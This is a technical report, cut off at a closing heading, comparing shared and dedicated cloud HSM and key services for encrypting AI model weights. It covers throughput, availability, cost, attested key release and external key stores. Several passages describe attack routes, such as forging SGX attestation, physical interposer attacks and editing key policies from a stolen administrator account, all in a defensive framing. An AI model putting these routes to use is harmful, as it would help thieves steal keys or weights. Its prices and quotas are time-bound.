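Microsoft Azure promises that its personnel can't access customers' keys in Managed HSM "even with physical access to the Managed HSM host machines and HSMs". The HSM cards have tamper protection, but the Intel SGX enclaves that hold their credentials run on the server's processor and use its ordinary memory. Intel promises less for SGX than Microsoft does for Managed HSM.

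Microsoft confirms that Managed HSM is built on SGX but doesn't name the processor generation. Microsoft says the SGX machines it announced for customers to rent, the DCsv3 series, use 3rd-generation Xeons, but Managed HSM may use something else. Together, the three attacks cover every Xeon generation from the third to Xeon 6, so unless Managed HSM runs on the older version of SGX, its processors are probably vulnerable to at least one.

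An attacker could try to read the partition credentials from the enclave's memory, or use a stolen attestation key to pass off their own program as a genuine Managed HSM enclave. Because the enclaves accept any peer whose report shows the correct signer, the fake enclave might receive the pool's ownership key, unless Microsoft also checks that the peer is running on one of Microsoft's own processors. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking against a list of approved processors, and some operators of blockchain networks are introducing such lists. A developer should ask Microsoft whether Managed HSM has one.

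Nobody has publicly demonstrated either attack on Managed HSM. An attacker would have to get into a locked rack, take control of the server's software and install the interposer, probably with the machine switched off. Microsoft's monitoring would detect a missing server and move the customer's enclave elsewhere, although it might classify the interruption as an ordinary hardware fault. An intelligence agency with help inside the data center could plausibly carry this out, but a criminal would be very unlikely to.

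The attacks weaken Managed HSM's main advantage over a shared service, which is protection against the provider's own staff. They don't weaken the protection of a direct connection to AWS CloudHSM, because it doesn't depend on enclaves. With any of these products, an attacker with this much access could open the developer's own server instead.

### Why so few cases are public

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud providers don't always disclose flaws in their own infrastructure when customers have no patch to install. A mistake in the permission check of AWS KMS or Google's Cloud KMS would be such a flaw, since the provider could fix it on its own servers without telling anyone. The Board recommended that providers publish all such flaws. Microsoft published the Entra flaw, although a researcher who intended to write about it had already reported it. A developer with enough bargaining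 power could make disclosure a condition of its contract.

The lack of reported break-ins at a key service is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. A developer will not report a theft if it mistakes the thief's unwrap request for normal use. Even a victim that knows it has lost a key may never learn how, and Microsoft had 46 hypotheses about how it lost its own.

The published cases also reflect which systems researchers can access. Anyone can buy a used server processor or open a test account in Entra, but outsiders would find it much harder to get one of the HSMs that Amazon builds for its own service. Microsoft appears in these cases more often than Amazon or Google partly because a government panel investigated it in depth and because its enclaves run on a processor that anyone can examine. The Board did find, however, that other major providers had security controls in their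 identity systems that Microsoft lacked in 2023.

Most of these discoveries also date from a time when finding flaws took a lot of skilled human work. dirkjanm found the Entra flaw by changing one identifier in a token and noticing an unexpected error message. AI systems can try many such changes and examine firmware for the kind of coding error that Bédrune and Campana exploited. Both attackers and defenders can use these systems, so the speed of repairs will matter more. A provider can correct its own front-end software in days. For a Marvell card, Marvell has to supply the fix, and a provider that wants to keep its certification then has to get the new firmware validated. That delay affects both shared and dedicated services.

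## How do throughput, availability and cost compare?

Shared key services cost far less than dedicated HSMs and leave the customer much less to operate. They can also be faster, but speed matters less for model weights than the published rates suggest. A developer that uses one data key per checkpoint instead of hundreds makes so few requests that almost any of these products can handle them.

### Quotas, benchmarks and card specifications

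The published rates measure different things. A quota is a limit the provider sets on each customer, often well below what the service can handle. A benchmark is a rate measured on particular hardware under particular conditions. A card specification is the manufacturer's figure for a whole device, which may serve dozens of customers.

| Product | Published rate per second | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
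| AWS KMS | 10,000, 20,000 or 100,000, depending on the region | Default quota, adjustable |
| Google multi-tenant Cloud HSM | About 500 | Default quota, loosely enforced |
| AWS CloudHSM key store | 1,800 per key store | Fixed quota |
| AWS CloudHSM, connected directly | 2,000 with two HSMs, 3,000 with three, 5,000 with six | Approximate benchmark for RSA-2048 signatures |
| Azure Managed HSM | 2,200 with AES-256, 1,100 with RSA-2048 | Benchmark for unwrapping on one partition |
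| Azure Cloud HSM | 10,000 with AES-256, 1,100 with RSA-2048 | Stated limit for unwrapping on one partition |
| Google single-tenant Cloud HSM | None published | |
| Marvell LS2 card | Over 1,000,000 | Manufacturer's specification for a whole card |

AWS KMS allows 100,000 symmetric operations a second in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland, 20,000 in six other regions and 10,000 elsewhere, according to AWS's *Request quotas*. AWS doubled the quotas in July 2024 (AWS, 2024), so older guides may give half these figures. Each quota covers one account in one region and includes requests that other Amazon services make for the customer. If Amazon's storage service encrypts the weight files under a KMS key, each file download counts as one request. AWS counts a request against the account that makes it, even if a different account owns the key, so a developer that divides its servers among several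 accounts gets several quotas.

A CloudHSM key store has a much lower quota of 1,800 requests a second, which AWS does not raise. All the accounts that use the key store share this quota, and other work on the same cluster can reduce the rate further.

In February 2026 Google switched to quotas that count tokens instead of requests. According to Google Cloud's *Quotas*, each project gets 3 million HSM tokens a minute by default in each region. Unwrapping a data key with a symmetric key uses 100 tokens, so the quota allows 30,000 unwraps a minute, or 500 a second. This is lower than Amazon's quota, but Google usually serves requests above the quota if it has spare capacity. It also sets default quotas well below that capacity and raises them on request. The shared top-level key would make a break-in very damaging, but it also lets each customer draw on the whole regional pool of HSMs.

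Google exempted single-tenant keys from its old HSM quotas, but it has not published a throughput figure for a single-tenant instance. A developer considering one should run a load test first.

AWS gives approximate signing rates for customers who connect to CloudHSM directly, but no rates for AES unwrapping. RSA unwrapping should run at about the same speed as RSA signing because both depend on the same slow calculation. AES unwrapping is probably faster.

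The signing rates are also consistent with a CloudHSM instance being one partition of a card rather than a whole card. Each HSM contributes about 1,000 RSA-2048 signatures a second, close to the 900 to 1,100 that Microsoft lists for one partition of a Marvell card. This evidence is not conclusive, because AWS's current HSMs produce elliptic-curve signatures several times faster than Microsoft's partitions do.

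Microsoft measured Managed HSM by running one type of operation at a time with a single key for five minutes, in what it calls optimal conditions. The test suits model weights fairly well, since a fleet of servers loading one checkpoint repeatedly uses one wrapping key. A pool can reach three times the one-partition rate when all its partitions are working, but Microsoft advises customers to count on two partitions, or on one if they need a guaranteed rate. Microsoft sets no quota on cryptographic operations. A customer that needs more capacity can add pools, up to Microsoft's limit of five per subscription in each region.

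According to Microsoft, Azure Cloud HSM and Managed HSM have the same RSA-2048 unwrap rate, but Cloud HSM is more than four times as fast with AES. Because the RSA rates match, Managed HSM's bottleneck is more likely to be the enclave that handles every request than the card behind it. If so, the lower AES rate is one drawback of the extra isolation the enclave provides.

Marvell (2025) advertises a million operations a second for a whole card, without naming the operation. That is about 450 times the AES rate of a Managed HSM partition. Providers can use the figure to help estimate how many customers a card can serve, but not what rate each customer should expect.

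The type of wrapping key can affect throughput more than the choice of product. A Managed HSM partition unwraps 2,200 data keys a second with AES-256 but only 160 with RSA-4096. At Google, an RSA-4096 decryption uses 14,000 tokens, so the default quota allows fewer than four a second. RSA's one advantage is that a training cluster can wrap new data keys with the public key on its own servers, without calling the HSM or needing permission to unwrap anything. AES is the better choice for a developer that doesn't need to wrap keys outside the HSM.

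### Loading a checkpoint onto 5,000 servers

Suppose a checkpoint has 400 files, each with its own data key, and 5,000 servers each load all of it. That requires 400 unwraps per server, or 2 million in total, which take 33 minutes at 1,000 unwraps a second and 20 seconds at 100,000 a second. With one data key for the whole checkpoint, the total falls to 5,000 unwraps, which take five seconds even at the slower rate.

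Those two rates are only illustrative. The table shows the same calculation with published rates, using default quotas and one working partition for each Azure product. It uses AES rates where they exist and, for CloudHSM, the RSA signing rate of two HSMs.

| Product | Rate per second | 400 data keys | One data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, fastest regions | 100,000 | 20 seconds | Under 1 second |
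| AWS KMS, slowest regions | 10,000 | 3 minutes | Under 1 second |
| Azure Cloud HSM | 10,000 | 3 minutes | Under 1 second |
| Azure Managed HSM | 2,200 | 15 minutes | 2 seconds |
| AWS CloudHSM, connected directly | 2,000 | 17 minutes | 3 seconds |
| AWS CloudHSM key store | 1,800 | 19 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Google multi-tenant Cloud HSM | 500 | 67 minutes | 10 seconds |

With all three partitions working, Managed HSM could finish the 400-key load in about 5 minutes. Google would probably take well under 67 minutes because it can serve requests above the quota, but a developer can't count on that extra capacity at busy times.

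Some of the unwrapping time adds no delay, because a server can unwrap the key for one file while it copies another. Over a 100-gigabit link, copying 2 terabytes takes at least 160 seconds. To keep pace, the key service would have to perform 12,500 unwraps a second with 400 keys, or 31 with one key. AWS KMS could manage 12,500 in its nine faster regions, and Azure Cloud HSM could probably do so with two partitions working. Every product in the table could manage 31.

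Using one key instead of 400 weakens security only slightly in this example, because each server would hold all 400 keys and an intruder on any server could decrypt the whole checkpoint either way. Separate keys are more useful when each server loads only some of the files and has permission to unwrap only those files' keys.

A developer that uses one key for many files has to make sure its software never repeats a nonce, the one-time number that Galois/Counter Mode requires for each encryption. Repeating a nonce under the same key can reveal data and let an attacker forge files. To avoid this, the developer can unwrap one key per checkpoint and have each server use it to derive a separate key for each file.

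Servers that connect directly to CloudHSM may spend longer logging in than unwrapping data keys. HashiCorp's *Increased Authentication Latency with AWS CloudHSM hsm2m.medium Instance Type* describes slow logins on the current type of HSM when many clients connect at once, as 5,000 servers starting together would. AWS released a firmware fix in December 2025, but customers with clusters from before December 20 also have to reset their users' passwords. A developer could instead keep a few servers logged in to unwrap data keys for the rest. Those servers would need strong protection, since anyone who controlled one could use the wrapping key.

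### What is an availability guarantee worth?

Servers that have already loaded the weights keep running if the key service fails, but new servers can't start and failed ones can't restart. An outage is therefore most disruptive when the whole fleet is restarting or demand suddenly rises.

Providers state their availability guarantees as a percentage of each month. A service that just met a 99.999% guarantee every month would be down for about 5 minutes a year.

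| Product | Guarantee | Downtime a year at that level |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS, standard key store | 99.999% | 5 minutes |
| AWS CloudHSM key store | None | No stated limit |
| AWS CloudHSM, HSMs in at least two zones | 99.95% | 4 hours 23 minutes |
| AWS CloudHSM, any single cluster | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Google Cloud HSM, requests from service accounts | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| Google Cloud HSM, other direct requests | 99.95% | 4 hours 23 minutes |
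| Azure Key Vault | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| Azure Managed HSM, two regions | 99.99% | 53 minutes |

AWS's *Key Management Service (KMS) Service Level Agreement* excludes problems that result from custom key stores. AWS guarantees the CloudHSM cluster behind a key store, but not the path through AWS KMS. A developer that uses a custom key store to combine dedicated hardware with a familiar interface therefore gives up the strongest guarantee in the table.

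Google's higher guarantee applies to service accounts, which are identities for software, so a fleet of servers would normally qualify. Google last revised the agreement in 2021, well before it launched its single-tenant service. The agreement covers "Cloud HSM" without distinguishing the single-tenant version from the shared one, so single-tenant customers should confirm that it covers them.

Microsoft has guaranteed 99.99% availability for the shared Azure Key Vault since 2021, according to Vumetric's security news digest *Uptime funk* (2021). Managed HSM reaches that figure only when the customer pays for a pool in each of two regions, according to Microsoft's *Enable multi-region replication on Azure Key Vault Managed HSM*.

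The percentages are hard to compare because the providers count downtime differently. For KMS, AWS averages the share of requests that succeed in each five-minute interval, so partial failures lower the figure. For CloudHSM, AWS counts a minute as downtime only if every request to every HSM in the cluster fails. A cluster would count as fully available even if only one overloaded HSM were still answering a few requests. Google counts downtime only when more than 10% of requests fail for at least five minutes in a row, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service and Cloud HSM Service Level Agreement (SLA)*. Google also excludes errors caused by its quotas.

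A provider that misses its guarantee owes the customer only a credit on future bills for the key service. If Google's multi-tenant service failed for seven hours in a month, leaving 99.03% uptime, the credit would be 10% of that month's bill. At the prices in Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing*, a developer that kept one wrapping key and loaded the 400-key checkpoint once would owe about $7 for the month and get a credit of 70 cents. AWS pays no credit of a dollar or less. The guarantee gives some idea of how reliable the provider expects its service to be, but the credit won't cover the cost of an idle fleet.

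### Recovery from failures

According to Microsoft, Azure Managed HSM synchronously copies keys, roles and access policies to all three of its partitions, so if one partition fails, no data is lost. Microsoft's control software sends new requests to the remaining partitions, but requests already in progress may fail and have to be retried.

The pool then repairs itself without any action by the customer. Microsoft Azure explains that the control software finds a healthy server with room on its card and starts a new enclave there. The new enclave joins the same way the secondary enclaves did when the pool was created, and the pool again has three working instances. This works even after two partitions are lost, but if all three are lost, the customer has to rebuild the pool from its security domain and a backup.

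A fire or power failure could disable all three in the pool at once, because their racks are in the same data center. A CloudHSM cluster can span several zones, as Google's single-tenant instances do.

Microsoft offers to copy the pool to a second region to protect against the loss of a data center. Both regions then answer requests, and if one fails, traffic moves to the other. Clients are supposed to look up the service's address again every five seconds, so the switch should be quick unless a client keeps an old address for longer. A new wrapping key can take up to six minutes to reach the second region, so a developer should wait before relying on it in both regions. Existing checkpoints aren't affected by this delay. Some large regions, including US East and West Europe, can currently be used only as the first region.

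CloudHSM customers must provide their own spare capacity. AWS recommends at least two HSMs in different zones for production, and one more than the cluster needs at peak load. It recommends at least three if newly created keys must survive a failure. A developer rarely creates wrapping keys, but losing one just after encrypting a checkpoint could mean losing the checkpoint.

A Google single-tenant instance can also stop working without an equipment failure if the customer misses the 730-day deadline for refreshing it. Enabling a disabled instance restarts the 730 days, according to Google Cloud, but administrators who have lost too many control keys to form a quorum can neither refresh an instance nor enable it. The wrapping keys should keep working until the deadline, so a developer can still unwrap its data keys and wrap them under a key elsewhere, but only if it notices the problem before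 the instance stops.

### The customer's operating duties

With AWS KMS or Google's multi-tenant Cloud HSM, the customer manages permissions, key rotation and deletion, and the provider looks after the hardware. Dedicated products have the same duties plus several more:

- For Azure Managed HSM, the customer has to look after the security domain and the private keys that open it, which Microsoft recommends dividing among at least three people. The customer also has to schedule its own backups, since Microsoft provides no scheduler. Microsoft recommends purge protection, which stops anyone, including Microsoft, from permanently deleting the pool or its keys during a retention period of 7 to 90 days.
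- For Google's single-tenant service, Google Cloud handles provisioning, configuration and monitoring, which leaves the customer the control keys and the refreshes.
- For a CloudHSM key store, the customer chooses the number of HSMs, manages their users and restores backups when necessary. AWS's *Are KMS custom key stores right for you?* warns that a configuration error could disconnect the key store or permanently delete a key. AWS has only limited sight of a customer's cluster settings and logs, so it may not be able to fix the problem.
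- With a direct connection to CloudHSM, the customer runs its own unwrapping service as well as the cluster, and needs someone on call whenever servers might have to load the model.

### A year in two regions

A developer might divide its 5,000 servers between two regions, keep a wrapping key in each, and have every server load the checkpoint once a day. If the product doesn't copy keys between regions, the developer can wrap each data key separately under each region's wrapping key and store both wrapped copies with the files.

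Google charges about $1 a month for a symmetric key in its multi-tenant HSMs and $0.03 for every 10,000 operations, so the two keys cost $24 a year before any operations. With 400 data keys per checkpoint, the fleet makes 730 million unwraps a year, which add $2,190 and bring the total to roughly $2,200. With one data key per checkpoint, it makes 1.8 million, which add about $5, for a total of roughly $30. Azure Key Vault Premium would cost about the same, based on RSA-2048 key prices reported by Infisical, which sells secrets-management software. AWS describes its standard key store as its cheapest option.

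A single-tenant instance at Google costs $3,500 a month, or $42,000 a year, with no charge for operations. Each instance covers one region, so the developer needs two, at $84,000 a year. A customer would have to make more than a billion requests a month to spend $3,500 on operations in the multi-tenant service, so few developers could justify a single-tenant instance by the savings on fees.

A Managed HSM pool cost $3.20 an hour in June 2026, according to CostBench's *Azure Key Vault pricing verification*. The price seems stable, since Dayeon (2023) quoted the same figure on Microsoft's forum in *Question about the pricing of using KMS+HSM (custom key store)*. At that rate, two pools would cost about $56,000 a year. Microsoft's *Key Vault pricing* lists only an hourly fee for a pool, but Microsoft's reliability guidance also mentions a charge for operations, so a buyer should ask Microsoft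 whether operations are billed separately.

In a blog post last annotated in 2021, AWS told customers to expect CloudHSM to cost at least $1,000 a month per HSM. At that rate, two HSMs in each of two regions would cost at least $48,000 a year, and three in each would cost at least $72,000. Current prices may be higher.

Staff time can cost more than the hardware. The next table is based on a security engineer costing the company $400,000 a year, and on rough guesses of how much of one engineer's time each product takes beyond what a shared service needs. A developer should replace those guesses with its own.

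| Product | Provider's charges | Extra staff time | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google multi-tenant Cloud HSM | $30 to $2,200 | None | $30 to $2,200 |
| Azure Managed HSM | $56,000 | 10%, or $40,000 | $96,000 |
| Google single-tenant Cloud HSM | $84,000 | 10%, or $40,000 | $124,000 |
| AWS CloudHSM key store, four HSMs | At least $48,000 | 25%, or $100,000 | At least $148,000 |
| AWS CloudHSM, connected directly, four HSMs | At least $48,000 | 100%, or $400,000 | At least $448,000 |

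Connecting directly to CloudHSM protects the wrapping key best from Amazon's staff, but it is also the most expensive option here, almost entirely because of the cost of the engineer. The estimate may be low, since one person can't be on call all year.

For a frontier developer, all of these sums are small next to the cost of the servers. If a server with eight accelerators costs $20 an hour, 5,000 idle servers cost $100,000 an hour. If the fleet could not load its weights for one hour, the loss would exceed the cost of a year of Managed HSM in two regions, including staff time. A small company might reasonably reject a dedicated HSM because of its price, but a frontier developer has more reason to worry about whether its own engineers can keep the HSM running as reliably as Amazon or Google runs a shared service.

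## Do limits on who can unwrap the key matter more than who owns the HSM?

Both shared and dedicated HSMs unwrap a data key for any caller they accept. Who owns the HSM therefore matters much less than the rules for accepting a request when the attacker is an outsider with stolen credentials or one of the developer's own employees. The strictest rule accepts only servers that can prove they are running approved software, and some dedicated HSMs don't support it. Ownership matters more when the attacker is the cloud operator, because the operator's own software enforces most of these rules.

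### Releasing a key only to approved software

A server normally identifies itself to the key service with a credential, which works just as well on a thief's computer. With attested key release, the server also has to prove what code it is running. Anthropic published a design for this with Pattern Labs, the security company now called Irregular. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a system in which the weights are readable only inside an enclave, which may be as large as a whole virtual machine. The enclave gets its data key like this:

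1. The server's hardware takes measurements, which are hashes of the boot process, the operating system and the program that will load the model.
2. The program creates a new key pair and keeps the private key in the enclave.
3. The hardware signs an attestation document containing the measurements and the public key.
4. The program sends this document and the wrapped data key to the key service.
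5. The key service verifies the signature and compares the measurements with its policy. If they don't match, it refuses the request.
6. The key service has the data key unwrapped, encrypts it with the public key from the document and sends it back.
7. The program recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the enclave.

A thief who has stolen only credentials can't produce a valid document. Copying one from a genuine server doesn't help, because only that server can decrypt the reply. An employee with permission to load the weights can't do so from a workstation either.

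The measurements identify the program but don't show that it is safe. An attacker who exploits a bug in an approved program, or adds malicious code before the developer approves it, can still get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which separate parties compile the same source code and check that they get identical files. Someone who can open the server may also be able to forge the proof, as Chuang and colleagues did with Intel's attestation keys.

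Old versions of the program are also a risk. If the developer fixes a flaw but leaves the old measurements in the policy, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and obtain the data key. The developer therefore has to remove the old measurements after each update. The new ones have to be added before the update, or the updated servers cannot load the model.

### How the three providers do it

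AWS KMS accepts attestation documents from two sources, according to AWS. One is Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments within a rented server. The other is NitroTPM, a virtual security chip whose attestation covers the whole server. Customers can't sign the documents with their own certificates, so a server in another cloud can't use this method.

NitroTPM is probably more useful for model weights, because AWS (2025) offers it on servers with GPUs and AI chips. A developer builds a machine image, records a measurement of its contents and restricts the wrapping key to servers with the same measurement. The image can leave out every way for the developer's own administrators to log in. AWS says customers could already configure servers this way but could not verify that a particular server had that configuration.

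The attestation rule protects the key only if no broader permission remains. AWS warns that its default key policy gives the customer's account full access to the key, including decryption. If a developer adds an attestation rule but leaves the default in place, a thief with the right credentials can still get the data key in readable form with an ordinary request.

Azure's version releases the wrapping key itself. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* says the feature works with both Key Vault Premium and Managed HSM. The developer creates the wrapping key as an exportable key and attaches a release policy to it. Microsoft's attestation service then gives a confidential virtual machine a signed token describing that machine. If the token satisfies the policy and the caller has permission, the machine receives the wrapping key, encrypted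 with the machine's own public key.

This gives up one of the main advantages of an HSM. An intruder who takes over an approved Azure machine may obtain the wrapping key and unwrap the data key of every checkpoint that the wrapping key protects, without making another request. With AWS KMS, the same intruder would get only the data keys that the machine had requested or could still request. A developer on Azure should therefore create a separate releasable key for each checkpoint.

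Developers who use Microsoft's sample policy should also add a condition that identifies their own software. As written, the policy accepts any virtual machine that uses AMD's memory protection and meets Microsoft's standard for confidential machines, whatever program it runs. A thief with stolen credentials could probably rent such a machine.

Google's version, Confidential Space, runs a program on a locked-down operating system inside a confidential virtual machine. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview*, a virtual security chip signs measurements of the boot components, the kernel and the program's container image. An attestation service checks the measurements and issues a token. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* explains that the key's owner sets conditions on the token in advance, and a program whose token meets them gets access to the encrypted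 data.

Google gives a program a credential after a successful proof, a step Intel describes as releasing the access credential. The program then uses the credential to request an ordinary unwrap. An intruder who stole the credential from a running program might be able to use it elsewhere until it expired, whereas a reply from AWS KMS is useless on any other server.

### Which dedicated HSMs support it?

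| Product | Attested release | What an approved server receives |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | Built in | The data key, encrypted for that server |
| AWS CloudHSM key store | Probably works | The data key, encrypted for that server |
| AWS CloudHSM, connected directly | The developer must build it | Depends on the developer's software |
| Azure Key Vault Premium | Built in | The wrapping key, encrypted for that server |
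| Azure Managed HSM | Built in | The wrapping key, encrypted for that server |
| Azure Cloud HSM | Not among the products Microsoft lists | Depends on the developer's software |
| Google multi-tenant Cloud HSM | Through Confidential Space | A credential for requesting unwraps |
| Google single-tenant Cloud HSM | Should work through Confidential Space | A credential for requesting unwraps |

Two entries in the table are inferences. AWS doesn't list attested requests among the features that custom key stores lack, but it doesn't explicitly say that they work either. Even if they do work, Amazon's software might hold the data key in readable form before encrypting it for the server. Google's two services share an interface and a permission check, according to Google Cloud, so the same conditions should apply to keys in either. A developer should test both inferences before moving its keys.

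Connecting directly to CloudHSM has a disadvantage, because the HSM accepts anyone with the right password and doesn't check what software they run. The developer would have to put its own program in front of the HSM to verify attestation documents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is difficult and that mistakes could create security holes. The program would also hold the HSM password, so it would need to run in an enclave itself.

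### Does the proof cover the accelerators?

The readable weights have to reach the accelerators, so an enclave on the main processor isn't enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches. In the stronger one, the accelerator has its own protected memory and attestation, and the weights are encrypted on their way to it. In the weaker one, the accelerator is attached to an enclave on the main processor, or to a virtual machine treated as one enclave, and the weights travel unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight".

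NVIDIA's H100 supports the stronger approach. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the key service releases the model key only after verifying the virtual machine, and the weights are readable only in protected processor and GPU memory. Microsoft's *Azure offerings* lists virtual machines that link an enclave on the processor to one on an H100. Google's Confidential Space with NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs is generally available, and its confidential machines with a newer Blackwell GPU are in preview, according to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026).

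Size is the main obstacle for a frontier model. According to Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*, Google offered confidential H100s in only three zones and only in a machine type with one GPU. Microsoft's machine also has one GPU. An H100 has 80 or 94 gigabytes of memory, depending on the version, so a two-terabyte model needs more than 20 of them. These GPUs have to exchange data over fast links, which also need protection, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave those links out of their design. A developer should ask its provider how many GPUs can share one protected environment and whether the links between them are encrypted.

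Chips made by the cloud providers may not offer the same protection. Amazon's instance attestation covers servers with AI chips, but AWS describes it as proof of the machine image, not of the accelerator, which looks closer to the weaker approach. Lugani and Narjala name only NVIDIA GPUs among Google's confidential accelerators, so a developer that runs its model on Google's TPU chips should ask whether they offer anything comparable.

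Other AI companies have published designs with different priorities. Cohere's *Security Model* aims to hide customers' prompts and the model's responses from everyone who runs the service, including Cohere. Google is providing protected Blackwell GPUs for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes users' AI requests, according to Lugani and Narjala. These projects suggest large companies consider the technology ready for customers' data. But a service can keep prompts private without protecting the weights from the model's own developer, and that protection is the harder part of stopping an insider.

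### Who can change the policy?

An attacker who can edit the key policy doesn't need an approved server. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker with a compromised AWS administrator account finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the wrapping key, adds a rule that permits their own requests, and decrypts the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* likewise says its design does not protect against a compromised administrator of the key-release service.

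A CloudHSM key store has the same weakness as the shared service, because AWS KMS policies control both. Google customers need to protect both the permissions on the key and the conditions on the attestation token. Azure customers attach the release policy when they create the key and should make sure nobody can loosen it later.

A developer can reduce the risk by taking the right to edit policies away from everyday administrators and requiring several people to approve each change in its own deployment system. This stops a lone employee from changing a policy and makes a stolen administrator account much less useful. The main drawback is delay, since every software update changes the measurements and needs approval. These controls don't restrict the cloud operator, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say could bypass the policies of a key service in its own cloud.

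### Requiring people to approve key use

None of the provider-run services appears to offer quorum approval for an ordinary unwrap. Such approval would be impractical anyway for a model in daily use. If 5,000 servers each loaded the model once a day, unwrapping one data key each time, the approvers would get a request about every 17 seconds.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline by default and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. Google's single-tenant service suits this well because a quorum can disable a whole instance. A developer could protect its unreleased checkpoints with a separate instance and leave it disabled, so nobody could unwrap the checkpoints' data keys until a quorum enabled it. AWS customers can similarly disconnect a CloudHSM key store, but AWS doesn't describe a quorum for reconnecting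 it.

Keeping the instance disabled until a quorum enables it is one of the few ways a dedicated HSM helps against the developer's own insiders. While the instance is disabled, one employee or one set of stolen credentials can't unwrap anything. Once a quorum enables it, the HSM again accepts every request that passes the usual checks. The developer also has to find enough approvers whenever it needs the weights, so a server that fails at night may stay down until morning. That may be acceptable for an archived or unreleased model, but probably not for one that customers are using.

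### Logs the operator can't edit

A log can reveal an unwrap that would otherwise pass as normal use, though it can't stop a theft. AWS records attested requests in the customer's CloudTrail log. Google always logs administrative operations on HSM keys, but customers must turn on data-access logging. Unwraps count as data access, so a developer that leaves this setting off may have no record of a stolen data key.

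Using one data key per checkpoint makes the log much easier to check. Each load should produce one unwrap, so the developer can compare the log with its own record of server starts and investigate any extra entry. The main drawback is the time spent investigating. A thief may have copied the weights by then, but the developer would at least know which checkpoint and credentials were involved.

An operator's employee who altered the key service might also be able to suppress its log entries. AWS suggests that customers consider a CloudHSM key store if they need to audit all use of their keys independently of AWS KMS and CloudTrail. But the HSM's log is not fully independent of Amazon, because AWS's own account on the HSM publishes it. A developer should also confirm that this log includes every decryption.

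### Importing the wrapping key

A developer can create a wrapping key on its own equipment and import it into a shared service. AWS lets the customer set an expiration date for imported key material, after which the service can no longer use it. Imported keys work as fast as ordinary ones and have the same availability guarantee. They also support attested requests, since AWS excludes only automatic rotation and one type of signing key.

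Importing mainly protects against losing access to the key, for example in a dispute with the provider. The developer also doesn't have to rely on the provider's random number generator. Importing doesn't stop anyone from sending an unwrap request while the key is in the service. Once the key material had expired, AWS couldn't comply with a government order to unwrap a data key, provided that its software had deleted every copy.

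The drawback is that the developer has to protect a second copy of the wrapping key. Someone who stole that copy might be able to unwrap data keys on their own computer without leaving an entry in the provider's log. A developer that already owns an HSM can keep the copy there, but one that would have to store it in a file or a safe may add more risk than it removes.

### Keeping the key outside the cloud

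With an AWS external key store, the wrapping key stays in a key manager that the customer runs outside Amazon's cloud. AWS's *External key stores* describes how AWS KMS encrypts each data key with its own key before sending it to the customer's key manager, which encrypts it again. Unwrapping the data key requires both sides, because the customer's key manager must remove the outer layer before AWS KMS can remove the inner one.

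Requests reach the key manager through a proxy, a program the customer also runs. AWS includes the caller's identity in each request, so the proxy can apply its own rules and keep its own log. The customer can stop all further unwraps by switching the proxy off. Attested requests should work with external keys, because AWS says these keys use the same commands and parameters as any other key.

This limits the operator more than any policy inside AWS KMS does. Amazon's staff can't unwrap a data key without sending a request to the developer, and neither can a government that compels Amazon. Even under a secrecy order, the request would appear in the developer's log. But the proxy relies on AWS KMS to identify the caller. Altered AWS software could send a request in the name of a legitimate server, and the developer might notice only an extra unwrap request.

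This arrangement is less reliable. AWS says requests can fail if the response time exceeds about 250 milliseconds. It recommends a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less and gives no availability guarantee. An AWS product manager compared the arrangement to "running your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path". AWS charges no more than it does for an ordinary key, but the customer has to buy and run the HSMs, the proxy and enough spare equipment to survive a failure.

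Google's External Key Manager follows the same basic idea and can also send the key manager a reason for each request. Google Cloud's listed reasons include access by the customer, a review by Google and a third party's demand for data. A developer could refuse every request except those for its own access, but it would still have to trust Google to report the reasons honestly.

A variant for confidential virtual machines removes more of that trust. According to Thales' *Google Cloud External Key Manager Resources*, it encrypts data keys all the way between the external key manager and the customer's machine, so Google's key service passes them on but cannot read them. The customer can also require the machine to be confidential. This combines attested release with a key outside Google's control, making the variant one of the better protections against the operator. It still depends on the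 processor to keep Google's staff out of the machine's memory.

Google has also announced a Confidential External Key Manager. Google Cloud's *Cryptographic proof* says customers will hold their keys in a fast and verifiable "confidential environment", but doesn't say where that environment runs or whether it includes an HSM. If the environment is software in an enclave on Google's servers, it would avoid the delays of an outside connection but be exposed to physical attacks on enclaves.

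Microsoft's equivalent, an addition to Azure Managed HSM, is in public preview, and customers need Microsoft's approval to use it. It is less suitable for model weights because Microsoft limits it to protecting stored data in Azure services and doesn't offer the full set of key operations. A developer also probably can't combine it with secure key release, which requires an exportable key, because the external key never leaves the customer's hardware. Microsoft's availability guarantee ends where the request leaves for the customer's equipment, which has 250 milliseconds to respond, according to Securosys' *Azure Managed HSM External Key Management*. Microsoft recommends the feature only to meet a regulation or contract, not to improve security.

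A developer can also bypass the provider's key service by building its own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one that runs on the developer's own machines, perhaps in another cloud. It could keep the wrapping key in an HSM, verify attestation documents itself and encrypt each data key for the approved enclave. A stolen cloud administrator account would no longer be enough to change the policy. Google Cloud supports this by letting outside systems validate its attestation tokens. The developer can also avoid relying on Google's own check by using Intel's verification service, which Lugani and Narjala say is now generally available for Confidential Space. With Nitro, Amazon both runs the server and signs the attestation document.

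Pattern Labs and Anthropic's most self-contained option runs the key service inside the serving enclave. The wrapping key then never leaves the enclave, and the design needs no HSM. Some current enclaves have no permanent storage, so at least one copy of the enclave would have to keep running to hold the key in its encrypted memory. If every copy stopped at once, the developer would lose the key and any checkpoint that depended on it.

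## What do weight-security standards and AI developers say about keys?

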